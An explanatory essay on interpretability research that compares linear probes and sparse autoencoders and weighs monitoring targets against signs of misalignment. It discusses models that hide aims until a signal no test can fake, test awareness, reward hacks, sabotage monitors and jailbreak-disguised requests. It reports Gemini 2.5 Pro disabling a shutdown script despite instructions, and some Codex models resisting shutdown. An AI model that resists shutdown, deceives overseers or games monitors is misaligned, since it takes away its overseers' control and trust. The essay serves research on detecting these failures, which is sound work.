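# Choosing what to look for inside AI models: monitoring needs versus signs of catastrophic misalignment

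## Probes, sparse autoencoders and the choice of a target

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model rather than what it outputs. Much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers often choose a concept or property, called the target, and try to detect or explain it in the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

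A detector could target "this user wants help with a cyberattack" or "this model is deceiving its overseers". A company with a public chatbot could use the cyberattack detector today. Building it is a monitoring job, meaning a concrete detection task in a running system, and whoever takes it on has to define an attack, decide what happens after a flag, and set a limit on cost and false alarms. People choose the deception target by asking what would matter most if a model were dangerously misaligned, that is, if it pursued ends or acted in ways that its developers did not intend. There may be very few confirmed cases of such deception, and nobody may have decided how to respond if the detector flags one.

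Researchers disagree about which kind of target is worth the effort, partly because the two most common tools, probes and sparse autoencoders, require quite different things of the researcher before the search begins.

### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which is often thousands of numbers long. A prompt of 500 tokens yields 500 such lists at each layer, so researchers usually pick one layer to study. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose the middle layer because they expected it to hold abstract concepts.

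Reading a model's list of activations one entry at a time seldom helps, because a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Most methods therefore assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted mixture of entries. Decent evidence supports this assumption for some concepts, but in at least some models it does not hold for all of them.

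### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label. The simplest is the linear probe, which scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w holds one learned weight per entry of x, b is a learned offset, and σ (the sigmoid function) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In a toy example, the activation is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1, 0.5, −2) and the offset is 0.5. The weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Adding the offset gives 1, and applying the sigmoid gives a score of about 0.73.

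To build a probe for the cyberattack target, researchers collect prompts, label each as an attack or not, run them through the model and record the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to bring the scores as close to the labels as it can. Since a prompt has many tokens, the researchers must also choose how to get one score for the whole prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, average the weighted sums over all tokens in their basic linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use only the last token's activation. The operator then picks a threshold, and the system flags any prompt that scores above it. Changing the threshold makes the probe stricter or more lenient without retraining it.

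All of this is supervised learning, so it depends on the quality of the labels. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can find only a concept that someone was already looking for and had defined precisely enough to build good data. Building that data for cyberattacks is laborious but feasible. Harmful requests closely resemble valuable defensive security work and, to some extent, ordinary coding, so the labelled set needs plenty of harmless examples that look like harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues give this difficulty as a reason for studying the domain.

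Deception is harder to label. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) plan for a developer who has thousands of examples of good behaviour and perhaps one to three verified cases of misalignment. One reason to expect so few cases is that a deceptive model might misbehave only when it expects to get away with it. Their experiments had to use stand-ins, which were spam emails and a benchmark in which a model contradicts what it evidently knows.

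Another problem for both targets is that a probe picks up whatever in the activations correlates with the label, whether or not the model uses it. If every deceptive example in the training set also contains a role-play instruction, the probe may detect role-play rather than deception.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and no named target. It is a small network of two layers that researchers train to take in an activation and reproduce it. The first layer, the encoder, turns the activation x into a much longer list z:

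z = ReLU(W x + c)

W and c are learned, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list:

x̂ = a + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

Each d is a learned direction in activation space, a is a learned offset, and the F directions together form a dictionary. Each item in the dictionary is a latent (called a "feature" in some papers), and its z value is how strongly it is active on the current token.

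With so long a list, copying the input would be easy and uninformative. Training therefore penalises activity as well as error. Templeton and colleagues minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + z_F‖d_F‖)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and λ sets how heavily active latents count against the result. Other designs simply keep the K largest entries of z and set the rest to zero. Either way, the network has to explain each activation with a few items from a large stock. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any token. The fit was loose. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves room for a good deal to go missing, and in the largest dictionary about 65% of the latents never became active in a sample of ten million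 tokens.

Researchers use sparsity in the hope that each latent will stand for one readable concept. To identify that concept after training, they look at the texts that activate the latent most strongly and ask what they have in common. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so another language model usually compares texts that activate the latent strongly with texts that do not, and proposes a description. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual check, in which a language model marks the texts that fit the description and researchers compare those marks with the latent's actual activity.

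Peng and colleagues describe the concept as an input to probing, because the researcher specifies it at the start, and as an output of a search through an SAE's latents. The search may turn up a familiar concept, but the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the one that mattered.

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contain latents that look relevant to both example targets, some for security flaws in code and others for lying, deception and power-seeking. Templeton and colleagues caution against concluding much from their existence, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself. A latent that responds to deception as a topic might well be active while a model summarises a spy novel.

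Researchers who use an SAE still have to choose which text to train it on and what to search for among its latents. Sharkey and colleagues report that, more often than not, no small set of latents captures the concept needed for a practical task. The training text may have been too narrow, the dictionary may have been too small, or the model may not use the same concepts as the researcher. Failing to find a deception latent is therefore weak evidence that a model is honest.

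### Probes built on latents

A k-sparse SAE probe combines the two tools by training a classifier on only k latents from the SAE's dictionary. To build one, Kantamneni and colleagues run labelled examples through the SAE and compute each latent's average activity on the positive examples and on the negative ones. They keep the k latents whose two averages differ most. Then they fit a logistic regression, the same kind of weighted sum as in a linear probe, on the activities of those k latents.

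The smallest possible k is 1, where a single latent serves as the detector. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this a 1-sparse probe. Kantamneni and colleagues use 16 latents when they want a probe that a person can read and 128 when they want accuracy. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI settle on about 1,000 of the 512,000 latents in their dictionary. A known weakness of the selection rule is that latents differ in scale, so it can choose a latent with large activations that separates the classes poorly over one with small activations that separates them well.

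A k-sparse probe needs labels, although the SAE features it uses were learned without them. The argument for using one is that a handful of readable concepts gives a classifier fewer accidental patterns to fit than thousands of raw entries do, and that a person can inspect the handful. Comparing a k-sparse probe with a linear probe tests the SAE features on a target that somebody has already named, so it does not show how well an SAE finds targets that nobody thought of.

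### Measuring errors

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Raising the score threshold for flagging lowers the first and raises the second. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (sometimes just AUC), the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5.

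Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and a probe catches 90% of the harmful ones at a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,089 flags, 90 are right, which is under 1%. Yet the probe is excellent by the usual yardstick: if the scores of each class follow a bell curve of the same width, these error rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.995. The trouble is the base rate, the share of cases that are harmful to begin with. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, uses the general formula. With base rate π, detection rate D (one minus the false negative rate) and false positive rate F, the share of flags that are right, known as precision, is

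πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless exchanges, for half the flags in the example to be right.

AUROC does not reflect any of this, because it compares one positive with one negative, regardless of how many there are of each. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical case with the same two error rates, in which precision drops from 47.6% to 8.3% as the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, while the AUROC stays the same. The problem is easy to overlook in testing because misuse is rare in the world but common in benchmarks built to study it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore avoids the F1 score, which depends on precision, and reports how much misuse a monitor catches at a fixed false positive rate.

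Rarity aside, AUROC averages over every possible pair of harmful and harmless cases, whereas the performance of a monitor with a tight limit on false alarms depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring harmless cases. Suppose 5% of harmless exchanges score above every harmful one and the other 95% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold low enough to catch a single attack also flags about 50,000 of every million harmless exchanges. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a similar failure in practice, in which a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%. Gao also shows how false alarms accumulate over repeated checks. If a monitor makes ten independent checks on a harmless task, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

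Whether 10,089 flags are too many depends on what happens after a flag. If a person spends five minutes reading each one, the review takes about 840 hours. If the system refuses every flagged request, it turns away 9,999 users who did nothing wrong. But in a cascade, where each flag sends the exchange to a slower and better classifier, low precision at the first stage does little harm, and the second classifier doesn't have to process the other 99% of the traffic.

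An operator can sample traffic to estimate how often users ask for help with attacks. It is harder to estimate how often models deceive their overseers, because a competent deception would also fool the person reviewing the sample.

### What a probe costs to run

The obvious alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads every exchange. Kramár and colleagues note that this can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, which takes negligible computation compared with running the model.

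The saving from probes depends on access to those activations. An outside party that has only the text must run it through its own model to obtain activations, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) notes that the saving does not directly carry over to that case.

SAEs require a lot of compute up front. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on activations from 136 billion tokens of general text and then 7.7 billion tokens of conversation before fitting a single classifier. Running a k-sparse probe afterwards can take fairly little compute if the encoder can calculate each latent's value separately. In the design that keeps only the K largest entries, whether a latent is kept depends on the values of the others, so the system must compute the whole dictionary. Tillman and Mossing avoided this by switching to a fixed cut-off for each latent after training.

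## The arguments for each way of choosing

Much of the case for starting from a monitoring job comes from disappointment with SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on them, and judged new designs mainly by how well they reproduced activations with a given number of active latents. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's later change of direction, Neel Nanda doubts that he learned much in the first half of that year. He found the work more productive once the team began asking what it could do with an SAE.

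### Why start from a monitoring job

The argument starts from the lack of a list of the concepts a language model really uses. Without one, nobody can judge whether an SAE's latents are correct, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a set of "true concepts" exists at all. Reconstruction error is a poor substitute. Zero error would be excellent but seems out of reach, and it is hard to say what a researcher gains when the error falls by a few percentage points.

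Convincing examples can mislead too. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gives an example in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image led a network to its classification, and in a photograph of a bird they highlight the beak, eye and silhouette. But in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and got maps that looked just as good, apparently because the technique was finding edges. A researcher who sees a pattern in the texts that most activate a latent could be misled in the same way.

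One protection is to pick a task that somebody can describe without mentioning interpretability, such as "make this model more honest". An interpretability method can do worse on that task than simpler methods, such as telling the model to be honest, showing it a few honest answers or training it further on the same data. "Find the circuit for this behaviour" allows no such comparison, because only an interpretability method could succeed at it. Stephen Casper, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2023), had already recommended engineering applications as a sign of whether the field was making progress, though he wanted a mix of applied and basic work. Barez, Haklay and colleagues propose in a position paper that researchers judge interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it enables outside the field.

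The argument also needs a link between present and future usefulness. Smith and colleagues hypothesize that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, they "should enable us to do something new today". On this view, a method that has no use today will probably not end up catching a deceptive superintelligence.

This is the easiest step to doubt, because it assumes that usefulness grows gradually with quality. If a dictionary of concepts helps with safety only once it is nearly complete, an incomplete one could fail every test now available and still be progress towards a useful one. Marks disagrees with much of DeepMind's choice of tasks but accepts this step, reasoning that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful. The step can also fail because the problem hasn't appeared yet. Researchers had theorised for years that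 models might behave differently when they recognise a test, but saw little of this before 2025, so until then they had hardly anything on which to try out a method for suppressing it.

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported a project built on this reasoning. They wanted an objectively measurable task that other people cared about, and among such tasks they looked for one where SAEs might have an edge. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals). They expected k-sparse SAE probes to handle the unfamiliar jailbreaks better than a linear probe, but the linear probe did better. Marks disputes what this result shows about SAEs.

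Requiring that results be measurable and interesting to outsiders pushes researchers towards monitoring tasks, where somebody wants the answer and can usually tell whether a flag is correct. Looking for tasks where their methods have an advantage may push them elsewhere. Nanda himself says that SAEs do well when researchers don't know what is going on in a model and need hypotheses, but lose to simple methods when researchers know which concept they want. A team that waits for a well-defined detection task will therefore mostly be working where SAEs are weakest.

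### Pragmatic interpretability

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had turned these lessons into a general programme. In its essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gives up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal and invites other researchers to do the same, though it still sees a place for some who want to continue.

A project under this programme usually starts with what the essay calls a North Star, an intermediate step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work people do) turning out well. Since researchers can't experiment on future models, they then choose a proxy task they can measure on a current one. They should ask whether success on the proxy would make them believe they had got closer to the North Star, and choose another proxy if it wouldn't.

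The team's worked example starts with the goal of knowing how well aligned future models are. That requires models to behave the same when tested as they do otherwise, so this becomes the North Star. The proxy task is to take a current model that behaves well because it has recognised a test, and suppress that recognition. The result can mislead, because if the model then behaves worse, the intervention may have pushed it towards bad behaviour directly rather than removing its awareness of the test.

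The essay advises trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe, or steering (adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does). The team followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being switched off. The model was working through maths problems in a computer terminal, with a warning that it would shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. This explanation may not apply to every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's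 Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clarified prompt.

The researchers chose to study shutdown resistance because it might be a sign of misalignment, but they settled the question with an objective test that took little effort. The pragmatic programme therefore doesn't fit wholly on either side of the choice between monitoring and misalignment. The team distinguishes its approach from applied interpretability, where the goal is to do a real present-day task, such as monitoring for misuse. It values applied work as a source of feedback and practical lessons, but uses its own tasks as stand-ins for other goals.

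The arguments about answer keys and honest feedback therefore support having some external test, but they don't show that it should be a monitoring job. The further reasons for choosing a monitoring job are practical: an operator will use the result, real traffic contains cases that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, and the benefit arrives soon. The importance of an early benefit depends partly on AGI timelines. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. In late 2025, it considered AGI within two to five years likely enough to favour work that would produce results in that time.

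A monitoring job also can't diverge from its purpose the way a proxy can. The essay gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes that it ought to lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception altogether. An operator who wants to catch requests for malware can still make many mistakes, but the benchmark is much closer to the goal.

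### Why start from misalignment

People who start from misalignment ask which dangerous failures other methods would miss. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks suggests as a rule of thumb that if people can easily elicit a bad behaviour and detect it from a model's inputs and outputs, ordinary machine learning will probably deal with it better than interpretability will. In that case, engineers can collect examples, label them and train on them.

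Much misuse is visible in the text. A request for malware is usually there even when the user disguises it, and a person or a second language model can read it. Probes are attractive for detecting misuse largely because they take little compute. Marks doesn't count a probe used purely as a classifier as interpretability, since nobody has to understand the model's computation to use it.

A model with a concealed aim may show no sign of it in its outputs. Marks imagines two models that behave identically on every input anyone can think to test. One is aligned, and the other aims to gain power and is waiting for an opportunity. It might wait for evidence that no test could fake. The traditional example is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is known to have factored it. However hard the developers work on their test set, it will contain no example of the second model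 misbehaving. The two models may still differ internally, because the second is thinking about whether it is in a test and would act differently if it concluded that it wasn't.

Another of his cases is a model that reports what it expects its overseers to believe instead of what it believes. Developers can easily produce questions on which the two beliefs would differ, but they can't label the answers, because the model knows more than they do about those questions.

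Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals will convince other people only if it rests at least partly on behaviour. Malign-looking internal reasoning could be enough if it also predicted what the model went on to do. A researcher who found something sinister in the activations of the waiting model would struggle to meet this standard, because the two models are assumed to behave identically. Researchers could try to create a difference in behaviour with a strategy Marks describes, in which they give the model an apparent chance to escape that it would normally recognise as a trap, and then alter its activations so that it no longer recognises the trap. If the model tries to escape, they have behavioural evidence. But they would have to rule out that the alteration itself caused the attempt, which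 is the same difficulty the DeepMind team faces in suppressing test awareness.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that he could not yet point to a success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, found the cause by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. If he had to vouch for a model himself, Potts would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term, and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working. The DeepMind team thinks researchers at Anthropic achieved a success later that year, when they suppressed a model's awareness of being tested during a pre-release audit.

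### Enumerative safety

Many researchers hoped to avoid choosing a target at all. Chris Olah, in *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research proposals, divided safety problems into known and unknown ones and wanted auditors to be able to catch problems that nobody had anticipated. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) described what that might require. A network can represent more concepts than its activations have entries by letting the concepts' directions overlap, which is called superposition. If researchers could undo the overlap, they could list every concept in the model. They could then check a claim such as "nothing in this model produces deliberate deception" by going through the list.

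A complete list of features is appealing because safety seems to need assurance about every input. Olah (2023) points out in *Interpretability Dreams* that machine learning normally measures average performance over some distribution of inputs, whereas "this model will never lie" is a claim about all inputs. He thought a complete set of features might help researchers make claims about all of a model's behaviour, but he called the idea vague and highly speculative. This strategy became known as enumerative safety. Marks thinks many people, perhaps most, were excited about SAEs because they saw them as a step towards it.

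Olah also had a reason to distrust targets that researchers choose in advance. Suppose an image classifier has a dog-head detector in one layer, and the layer before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict a dog's head very accurately, so a linear probe on the earlier layer will find a "dog detector" even though that layer may have no such concept. The probe may still be good enough for an operator who only wants to flag pictures of dogs, although it could miss a dog whose snout is hidden. The error is much more serious for someone who wants to know whether a model intends to deceive.

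Lewis Smith of the DeepMind team, giving his own views in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions whether the complete list exists. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with too many latents could learn nine items, one for each combination such as "red triangle", instead of the original six, which would make the list longer but our understanding worse. Other items might make no sense by themselves. For example, a variable that counts how often some internal procedure has run has a clear role in the computation, but the texts that activate it might not reveal that role.

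Some of what a model knows may not correspond to any dictionary entry. Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a chess player can know how a knight moves without storing the rule anywhere, because the knowledge is spread across many habits and heuristics. If a tendency to deceive were spread out in the same way, an auditor could check every entry in a perfect dictionary and never find it.

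The existing dictionaries are also incomplete. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when researchers make SAEs larger, the new latents capture concepts that smaller SAEs had left in the reconstruction error, and that this error shows no sign of disappearing. That is a problem for anyone who needs to rule something out, but it matters less to a researcher who wants a few surprising hypotheses about a model and can test them by other means.

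### Knowing the target but lacking the data

Marks puts only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in finding problems that nobody anticipated. He suspects that Nanda and his colleagues put nearly all of it there. Marks thinks most of the value lies in "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". In such cases, the researcher knows what to worry about but can't assemble examples that separate it from something innocent.

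In his medical example, a hospital group wants a classifier for pneumonia, but all its X-rays of sick patients come from hospital A and all those of healthy patients from hospital B. The classifier learns to tell the hospitals apart. To get better data, the group might have to spend a lot of money and move sick patients around.

Marks and his coauthors tested their method for such cases, SHIFT, on professional biographies. Every professor in their training set was a man and every nurse a woman. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model and tested it on a balanced set, with men and women in both professions. It was 87% accurate at predicting gender and only 62% at predicting profession. The researchers used SAEs to find the 67 latents that contributed most to its decisions, judged from example texts that 55 of them concerned gender, and switched those off. Accuracy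 on profession rose to 89%, and to 93% after they retrained the final layer on the original data. A classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT did not use, was also 93% accurate.

Marks later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier works about as well as SHIFT. He also accepts that SHIFT would do worse than training on newly written biographies of female professors and male nurses. But he thinks interpretability researchers can show that their insights are real by beating other methods that get the same restricted data, even if they can't beat methods without that restriction.

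A commenter replying to Marks did not expect the problem to arise much in practice, since anyone willing to put serious effort into interpretability could put the same effort into making the data. Marks advises people outside research to try making the data first. The dispute is over how often effort is enough. It clearly is for the biographies, and it probably is for most kinds of misuse, where people or language models can write thousands of harmful requests and similar harmless ones. It may not be for the X-rays. Effort doesn't help with a model that waits for a signal nobody can fake, but only because the case is defined that way, and nobody knows whether such a model will ever exist. I read the 35% as one well-informed person's judgement, since no experiment so far could confirm it.

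SHIFT also relied on people recognising the unwanted concept when they saw it, which was trivial for gender. For the model that reports what its overseers believe, researchers would need to tell a latent for "true" from a latent for "true according to clever humans", and the two might be active on almost the same texts. Marks expected this step to fail with the tools he had, and hoped for ways to interpret a latent by its role in the model's computation.

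### Objections to working from tasks

Many critics of task-driven research think it misunderstands how scientific discovery happens. Newton could not have said what mechanics would be useful for before he had worked it out, and a demand for results within ten years might have pushed him towards work that seemed more practical. Olah expected a field as young as interpretability to learn more from researchers following their curiosity and taste than from researchers reasoning backwards from safety goals. Potts lists subjects that people once dismissed as irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and information theory before digital communication.

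The DeepMind team agrees with much of this. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do, but they think some of the field should do it. They complain that researchers already do too much of it because it is enjoyable. They suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that shows whether the findings are real. A researcher who hasn't found such a task can extend the period once.

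Potts's list also includes only successes. It leaves out elegant theories that never found a use, such as the many in mathematics, and for this reason Marks argues that a first practical application is better evidence of future usefulness than elegance is. Experience within the field is better evidence against a strict rule. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on test awareness, uses objective tasks mainly as a final check and finds them of little help before then. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at exploratory work, but doubts that most researchers could safely copy its approach.

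Another worry is that pursuing a metric will displace understanding. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort and adds complexity, and researchers who do it have to compete with people who just rewrite the prompt. Methods that improve the metric will be kept whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. On this view, researchers should choose between improving the metric and understanding the model, because a project that attempts both will improve the metric slowly and produce poor science.

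The team replies that a task can itself test understanding. Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues to discover it. They can also predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, and then test the prediction. This answers the objection that tasks must be shallow, but researchers still face pressure to drop a promising explanation when an easier method gets the same score.

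Explanations matter more for some targets than for others. An operator who wants to block malware requests needs accurate flags but doesn't need to know why they are accurate. If a model plants a security flaw in the code that monitors it, its developers need more than a high score from a detector. They need to know whether the model was scheming or confused, because the two call for quite different responses.

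### How the criteria compare

The two starting points differ most in what a researcher has to work with on the first day.

| | Starting from a monitoring job | Starting from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the target | The operator who will act on a flag | Researchers, from a theory of how a model could become dangerous |
| Labels | People can usually collect or write examples and mostly agree on them | Few or no confirmed cases, so staged ones stand in |
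| Frequency | Usually low, but sampled traffic gives an estimate | Unknown, and hard to estimate by sampling |
| Feedback | Direct, since reviewers can check flags | Indirect, through proxy tasks that may not track the real danger |
| Cost of a miss | Often limited to one user's harm, though the worst misuse could kill many people | Possibly catastrophic and impossible to reverse |

Many targets fit both ways of choosing. Suppose a company lets an AI agent edit its software and run commands. The company would like to know if the agent disables a safeguard or inserts a vulnerability. That is a fear about misalignment, but it is also a monitoring task, because the company can define the forbidden actions, pause the agent when a detector flags one, and decide how many false alarms its engineers will tolerate. The DeepMind team would like probes for scheming, deception and sabotage to be the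 first stage of a cascade in such a system.

A general tool for studying misalignment could serve the same company. Marks suggests building a lie detector that works on any statement a model makes, then applying it to the model's statement that the code it just wrote contains no reward hacks, meaning tricks that pass the automatic tests without doing the work. Experience with monitoring can also help with misalignment. Some companies already run probes against misuse, and the practical problems they solve, such as handling very long texts with little computation, will come up again when monitoring an agent for sabotage.

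But the sabotage monitor also has the data problem from the right-hand column. The company can instruct a model to commit sabotage and train a probe on the results. It is an open question whether a model following such an instruction has the same activations as one acting on its own hidden aims, and the company may have no genuine case of sabotage to check against.

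## The DeepMind experiment on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues were surprised to find that a linear probe outperformed SAE probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks. This result contributed to Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritize SAE research. How much weight it deserves depends on the details of the experiment.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers used Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model with about nine billion parameters that Google has released publicly. They read its activations at layer 20, where their probes worked most reliably, and took their SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection DeepMind had released earlier.

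A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking the model to do or enable harm. The label didn't depend on the model's answer, so a harmful request still counted as harmful when a jailbreak got the model to comply. A detector of refusals would miss successful jailbreaks, which are the cases an operator most needs to catch.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The team then made both classes harder to recognise. It disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, mostly role-play framings, and added harmless requests about harmful text, such as counting its words. A probe that detects only alarming vocabulary would wrongly flag the word-counting request.

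For the out-of-distribution set, the team changed both the sources and the alterations. It drew on AdvBench (another set of harmful requests), a benchmark that includes toxic-looking prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal set of chat data. Two jailbreaks and two of the innocent alterations appeared only in this set. Where jailbreaks of the same type differed in strength, the team used the weaker ones for training to make the final test harder. It avoided very long alterations because they slowed the work, so the experiment provides little evidence about long inputs, which linear probes later had trouble with. The final dataset had 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

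The DeepMind researchers compared a linear probe on the activations with k-sparse SAE probes that used 1 to 50 latents. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations to test whether the SAE had kept the information the task needs. Nobody would deploy this last probe, since the original activations are available.

The first results disappointed the team, who wondered whether the comparison was fair. The Gemma Scope SAEs for this chat model had been trained on web-style text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own conversations. If harmful intent is mainly a concept for conversations, that text might have given the SAEs little opportunity to learn it. The researchers therefore trained the SAEs further on chat data (fine-tuning). Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked about as well. Adding the probe's own prompts to the training data made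 no clear difference, and neither did resetting some latents to make room for new concepts.

### What the probes detected

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. The researchers had not expected it to do so well on a task that seemed complicated.

No single latent could fit even the training set, so the SAEs had evidently not learned one latent for "harmful intent" in the benchmarks' sense. SAE probes with more latents did fit the training set. The post's summary gives the number needed as about 20, but the detailed results show most of the gap to the linear probe closing with 5 or more. These probes were almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind as the training data, but their performance dropped more than the linear probe's when the datasets and jailbreaks changed. Two ways of selecting the latents gave similar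 results.

Fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap. The best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE sometimes came close to the linear probe, but the gap never disappeared.

The probes trained on reconstructions show most precisely what the reconstructions lost. The table shows how much lower their AUROC was than that of a probe trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Training set | Test set | Out of distribution |
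|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar prompts but 16 to 27 times larger on unfamiliar ones. A fall from 0.999 to about 0.95 means that the probe ranks a harmful prompt below a harmless one in about 1 pair in 20, instead of 1 in 1,000.

### Why the team had expected the opposite

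The prediction assumed that a probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training set. Noise helps only with the examples in that set, spurious correlations hold throughout the original datasets but not elsewhere, and true signal holds everywhere. Enough data stops a probe from relying on noise, and both types of probe did nearly perfectly on new prompts from the original datasets. Any difference on the out-of-distribution set therefore had to come from how well each type separated signal from spurious correlations.

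The researchers assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, plus some verbal habits of jailbreak writers. If the SAE had a latent or a small cluster of latents for each, a probe restricted to a handful of latents would find those concepts and, unlike a linear probe, have no capacity left to fit spurious patterns in the data.

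The researchers list several possible reasons for the failure and guess that more than one applies. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts. If so, a sparse probe would use too few concepts to capture it, even with a perfect dictionary. The researchers would consider this a fundamental problem with SAEs if good dictionaries usually fail to isolate the concepts people need. "Harmful" may also be a loose label that depends on the values of whoever wrote the rules, though it would then be odd for a linear probe to work so well on new datasets.

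The dictionary's own latents may blur the relevant concepts or leave some out. The reconstruction results support this explanation. A probe on the reconstruction can use everything the latents encode, so a limit of 20 latents can't explain that probe's worse performance.

An SAE may also represent spurious cues as cleanly as real ones. For example, it can easily have a latent for question marks. If "contains a question mark" and "violence" both separate the training data, sparsity doesn't make a probe more likely to rely on "violence".

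Peng and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the activation it came from. This explains why SAE probes start at a disadvantage, but the original hope was that losing information would help them, provided that information was misleading. SAE probes did only slightly worse on familiar prompts, which shows that the SAEs kept nearly everything the probes needed there and that the lost information mattered mainly when the prompts changed.

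A reader commenting on the post suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own concept of harmful intent, which agrees with the benchmarks' concept in almost every case but not all. A sparse probe would then score lower for matching the model's concept where the two differ. The reader thought it would be more damning for SAEs if they failed to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse after reading part of a prompt. An operator enforcing a usage policy needs the policy's definition of harm, but the model's definition may be more useful for predicting what a model will do, and this experiment's scoring did not reward finding it.

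### The question-mark latent

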